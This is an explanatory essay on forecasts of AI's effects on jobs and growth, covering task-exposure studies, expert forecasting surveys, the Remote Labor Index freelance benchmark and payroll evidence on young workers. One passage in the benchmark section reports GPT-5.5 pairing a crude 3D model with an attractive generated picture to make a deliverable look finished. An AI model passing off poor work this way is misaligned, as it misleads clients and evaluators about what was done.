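In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, Genewein and 13 colleagues consider what would happen after AGI, without predicting when it will arrive. One of their answers requires neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of computation that now produces famous proofs, even if the best models never improved again. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with what machines did to manual work.

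Cheap work of this kind might not be enough where people compete. If attackers and defenders in computer security both get a thousand times more AI for their money, each may have to spend as much as before to keep up. The most valuable tasks may also keep moving to newer models that need far more computing power.

If AI surpasses the human level, they expect it to transform one field after another rather than cause a single break on the day AGI arrives. AI systems can share what they learn directly, for example by averaging the changes that training makes to many copies, whereas people have to put their experience into words. A group of AIs could therefore improve much faster than any organisation of people. Even a superintelligence would face physical limits, and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

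Genewein and colleagues think the speed of AI progress depends on how fast AI adds to research compared with how fast research gets harder. If AI raises the amount of research by 40% a year and the problems get 35% harder each year, the pace of progress rises by almost half over a decade. If the problems get 45% harder each year instead, it falls by almost a third. After one year, the two cases differ by only about 7%, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the measurements made so far.

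## 2023–2026: job forecasts while the arrival of general AI is disputed

The job forecasts of 2016 were based on the assumption that general AI was decades away. Since the release of ChatGPT, forecasters have had to choose their own assumptions about when it will arrive. Many still treat AI as a tool and ask which tasks it could speed up. Others give separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. The heads of some AI companies expect something close to general AI within a few years, and they predict much larger job losses than most economists do.

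### Which tasks a language model could speed up

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much American work language models could speed up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, the database of jobs that Frey and Osborne had used, and sorted its tasks into three groups:

- A task has no exposure if a language model would save little time or make the result worse.
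- It has direct exposure if a person with a chatbot could do it equally well in half the time or less.
- It has indirect exposure if a chatbot isn't enough, but someone could build software around the model that would halve the time.

Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks, two with direct exposure and four with indirect exposure. The job's exposure is 20% if only direct exposure counts and 60% if indirect exposure counts fully. Eloundou and colleagues preferred to give indirect exposure half weight, which makes it 40%. The choice of weight greatly affects the results, shown here based on human raters' judgments.

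| What counts as exposed | Share of all tasks | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 3% |
| Indirect exposure at half weight | 31% | 19% |
| Both in full | 47% | 49% |

So in 2023, most of the potential effect on work depended on software that people had yet to build.

Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, the reverse of the pattern in the White House report of 2016. O*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they require, and pay rises with each zone. In the lowest zone, with median pay of about $30,000, no workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed (counting indirect exposure at half weight). In the fourth zone, 35% of workers were in such occupations, as were 26% in the fifth, where median pay was about $81,000. Jobs that rely on writing and programming scored high on exposure,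 while those that rely on science and critical thinking scored low. Eloundou and colleagues found that manual work protected workers most clearly, whereas Frey and Osborne had assumed that creative and social skills would protect them.

The scores are rough. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the jobs they were rating. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters about direct exposure 81% of the time. That is not much higher than chance: two raters who each picked 15% of the tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time, because both would leave most tasks out. Agreement was much better on whether a task had any exposure at all.

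Exposure also isn't job loss. Eloundou and colleagues didn't try to predict how many jobs would disappear, and they gave no dates.

Their method, like that of the studies behind the 2016 report, works only while AI can do some mental tasks but not others, because if AI could do all mental work, nearly every desk task would fall into the exposed groups.

### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

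A more direct approach is to ask people what they expect under each assumption about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do household and factory work faster than people. Such AI would be general AI by most definitions.

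Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and a moderate one 47%, leaving 39% for slow progress. They then forecast the American economy twice, first based on their own view of how AI would develop and then assuming rapid progress. These are the median answers.

| | Economists' own view of AI | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
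| Adults working or looking for work in 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |

Even if these economists were certain of rapid AI progress, rather than giving it a 14% chance, their growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point. The United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, without advanced AI. In the AGI scenarios that Korinek and Suh simulated, by contrast, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year.

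The researchers split the variation in forecasts for the economy in 2050 into parts, and found that beliefs about what a given level of AI would do to the economy mattered more than beliefs about how soon it would exist, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Economists were also very unsure of their own answers. Their 80% ranges for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

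In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited delays and bottlenecks. Power stations and data centres take years to build, and electricity and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. These are good reasons to expect little effect by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after the scenario's robots and AI chief executives become available. A few economists suggested instead that so many people might leave work that measured output would suffer.

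The LEAP panel, which includes computer scientists and people in industry as well as economists, expects a larger effect. In its tenth round, in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Experts expected much less benefit for developing countries, where growth would stay close to 6%. Some thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

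LEAP's forecasts about work, from its first rounds in 2025, don't depend on a scenario. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The panel also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued, a difference of several million jobs.

### The same AI with different job losses

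Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more pessimistic. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this warning as an example of the growing concern. Amodei also thought unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years. That August, when someone wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right.

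The economists in the survey forecast unemployment of only 6% under rapid progress. Some people who lost their jobs would stop looking for work, and so wouldn't count as unemployed. The AI in the economists' rapid scenario is at least as capable as the AI Amodei expects, so their forecast must differ from his because of what employers do with it.

Suppose that by 2030, AI can do half the work in entry-level office jobs. If 90% of employers use it for everything it can do and cut staff to match, 45% of those jobs disappear, which is close to Amodei's figure. With the same AI, if only half of employers use it, for a third of what it could do, and turn half of the time saved into job cuts, the loss is about 4%. A forecast of mass unemployment within five years is correct only if all these fractions are high by then.

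*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that AI will change work slowly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took a long time to do it. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Laboratory progress directly speeds up only the first. Hospitals, banks and courts have to learn where a system fails, change their procedures and settle who is liable, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades whatever the models can do. They think a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

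The rapid adoption of AI is the obvious evidence against them. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. But people can try a chatbot without depending on it. The share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure of dependence, and it was about 4% in LEAP's starting figure.

A more serious objection is that the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe come mostly from people having to reorganise work around a limited tool. A general system could do much of the reorganising itself, and could join a company like a new employee, by reading the manual and asking questions. New firms could also start without any old procedures to change. This would remove some of the delay in software or marketing, but less in medicine or law, where the delay protects patients and clients from a system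 that nobody has good reason to trust yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption therefore still depends partly on whether general AI arrives, a question they had hoped to make less important.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The first fraction in the calculation, the share of real work that AI can do, has become easier to measure since 2023. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound effects. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was about 29 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

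An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
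| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. AI did almost none of the freelance work in this test to a professional standard in late 2025, and about two-fifths of it a year later.

Some of the early improvement came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, each agent could spend $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 could spend $150, work for up to 24 hours and use more than thirty professional programs, while a second AI criticised its drafts. Employers can give their agents the same resources, so the scores are still a fair measure of how much work AI can do, but they're a less reliable guide to how much the underlying models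 improved.

Failed attempts also cost money. If every attempt cost the full $150, each usable result would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3%, it would cost about $360, which is less than the average project but more than the median one, and someone would still have to find out which attempts failed. The real figures are lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but these estimates show why a success rate of one in six may displace very few workers, while two in five could displace many more.

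Checking AI work is harder than it looks. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen 3D model alongside an attractive picture from an image generator. An AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that human judges gave.

A result from the freelance projects complicates forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons. AI fails more often on METR's software tasks as they get longer, but its success rate on the freelance projects didn't fall as the time a person would need increased. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a typical 27-hour job in other fields, or that it can't do a longer one.

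Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an AI is general, because the test leaves out projects that involve physical work, talking to the client or waiting months to see whether something worked. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and two similar tests are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Unlike a freelancer, who gets a written brief, an employee often has to work out what the problem is.

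Epoch AI tried to close this gap by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's own index of AI ability, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements saves a colleague time if the missing third is easy to spot and fix, but otherwise the colleague may have to redo all of it.

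### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the payroll company ADP. They revised the paper in August 2026 with data up to June. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people in any month, and compared occupations by exposure to AI and workers by age.

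They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* gives the changes behind this figure. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% lower). About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as nursing assistant or electrician's apprentice, and that growth may have nothing to do with AI.

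Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and didn't dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where they use it to help them do the task, employment was flat or rising. The gap has also widened on the same measure, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026). (Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and 16%, but used a different calculation.)

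Critics offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to remote work or to overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations or adjusted for interest rates and remote work.

Education is a bigger problem. When the researchers adjusted for it, the gap shrank by about half and was barely statistically significant. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so part of the gap may reflect a worse market for graduates generally. But AI could have worsened that market, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect they were trying to measure. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI did, and the divergence is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers call their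 results early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

Germany has a similar pattern. The Ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, compared employment in 140 occupations since the third quarter of 2022. In the most exposed occupations, total employment grew by 1.8%, but the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo*. Ifo warns that the fall may be because there are fewer people of that age or because they are staying in education longer.

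If AI is the cause, the age pattern suggests what kind of AI employers are using. A system able to do all desk work at a competitive price would threaten a 45-year-old accountant at least as much as a trainee, since the accountant costs more. Present systems seem to replace the knowledge people have when they leave university, which is largely in books, but not what they learn from years in a particular job. This fits current models, which are weak at lasting memory and at learning after training, though the pattern may also arise because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. If experienced workers began to fall behind too, that would be better evidence of general AI than any further decline among the young.

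### Studies that find little or no effect on jobs

In 2026 Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that new graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to college. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump, and it didn't rise significantly relative to any of these groups. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

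This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teaching assistant lowers employment in an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. But Fairlie and Wu's result rules out the more alarming reading of the payroll data, that large numbers of young people who would have had office jobs are now out of work.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo found the opposite pattern from the payroll study. They measured exposure to AI by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. Across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, they found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations that use AI most. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, while top earners showed no significant change.

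Averaging may explain the difference in employment. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25 and employment in that group falls 19% behind, the whole occupation falls behind by less than 2%, which is easy to miss. The difference in wages is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at base pay, while Edlich and Slok looked at inflation-adjusted wages for whole occupations, and things other than AI also changed in low-paid work after 2023. Until someone reconciles the two findings, there is little reason to believe either that AI cuts jobs but not pay or that it cuts pay but not jobs.

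### The American economy in autumn 2026

The latest national figures do not suggest a jobs crisis. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to official data quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). Accounting, legal and financial firms mostly added jobs that month, though their growth over the past few years has been weak. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment could still come true by 2030, but these figures show no move towards it yet.

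The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In the first half of 2026, employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts. If shrinking and closing businesses still destroy about 6% of American jobs every quarter, as they did in 2016, these cuts are less than 1% of the jobs lost in those six months. The count misses firms that don't disclose AI's role in their cuts and firms that don't replace people who leave. It may also include some firms that blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales.

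Some industries show signs of change. ADP's figures for November show 76,000 new private-sector jobs (Freedom Bunker, *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down*, 2026). Since December 2025, health, education and construction have accounted for 85% of the increase, while professional and business services have lost 108,000 jobs, about half a percent of the sector's more than 20 million. Economists at Goldman Sachs now find a statistically significant relationship between higher AI use in an industry and both weaker job growth and higher unemployment. They estimate that a quarter of American workplaces use AI.

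We can't tell from these figures whether general AI is here or close. The payroll study ends in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, and the model that completes two-fifths of freelance projects is even newer. Neither model has been out for as long as companies usually take to change how many people they hire. We would expect weak effects on employment if general AI were decades away, but also if it had arrived in September and most employers hadn't yet found a use for it.

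Output figures are just as ambiguous. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly what economists forecast for a world of rapid AI progress. But much of the current boom comes from building data centres, and that spending counts towards growth whether or not AI ever does the work people do now. The building also benefits electricians for as long as it continues. Goldman's economists estimate that construction work connected with data centres has gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the trend in the rest of the industry.
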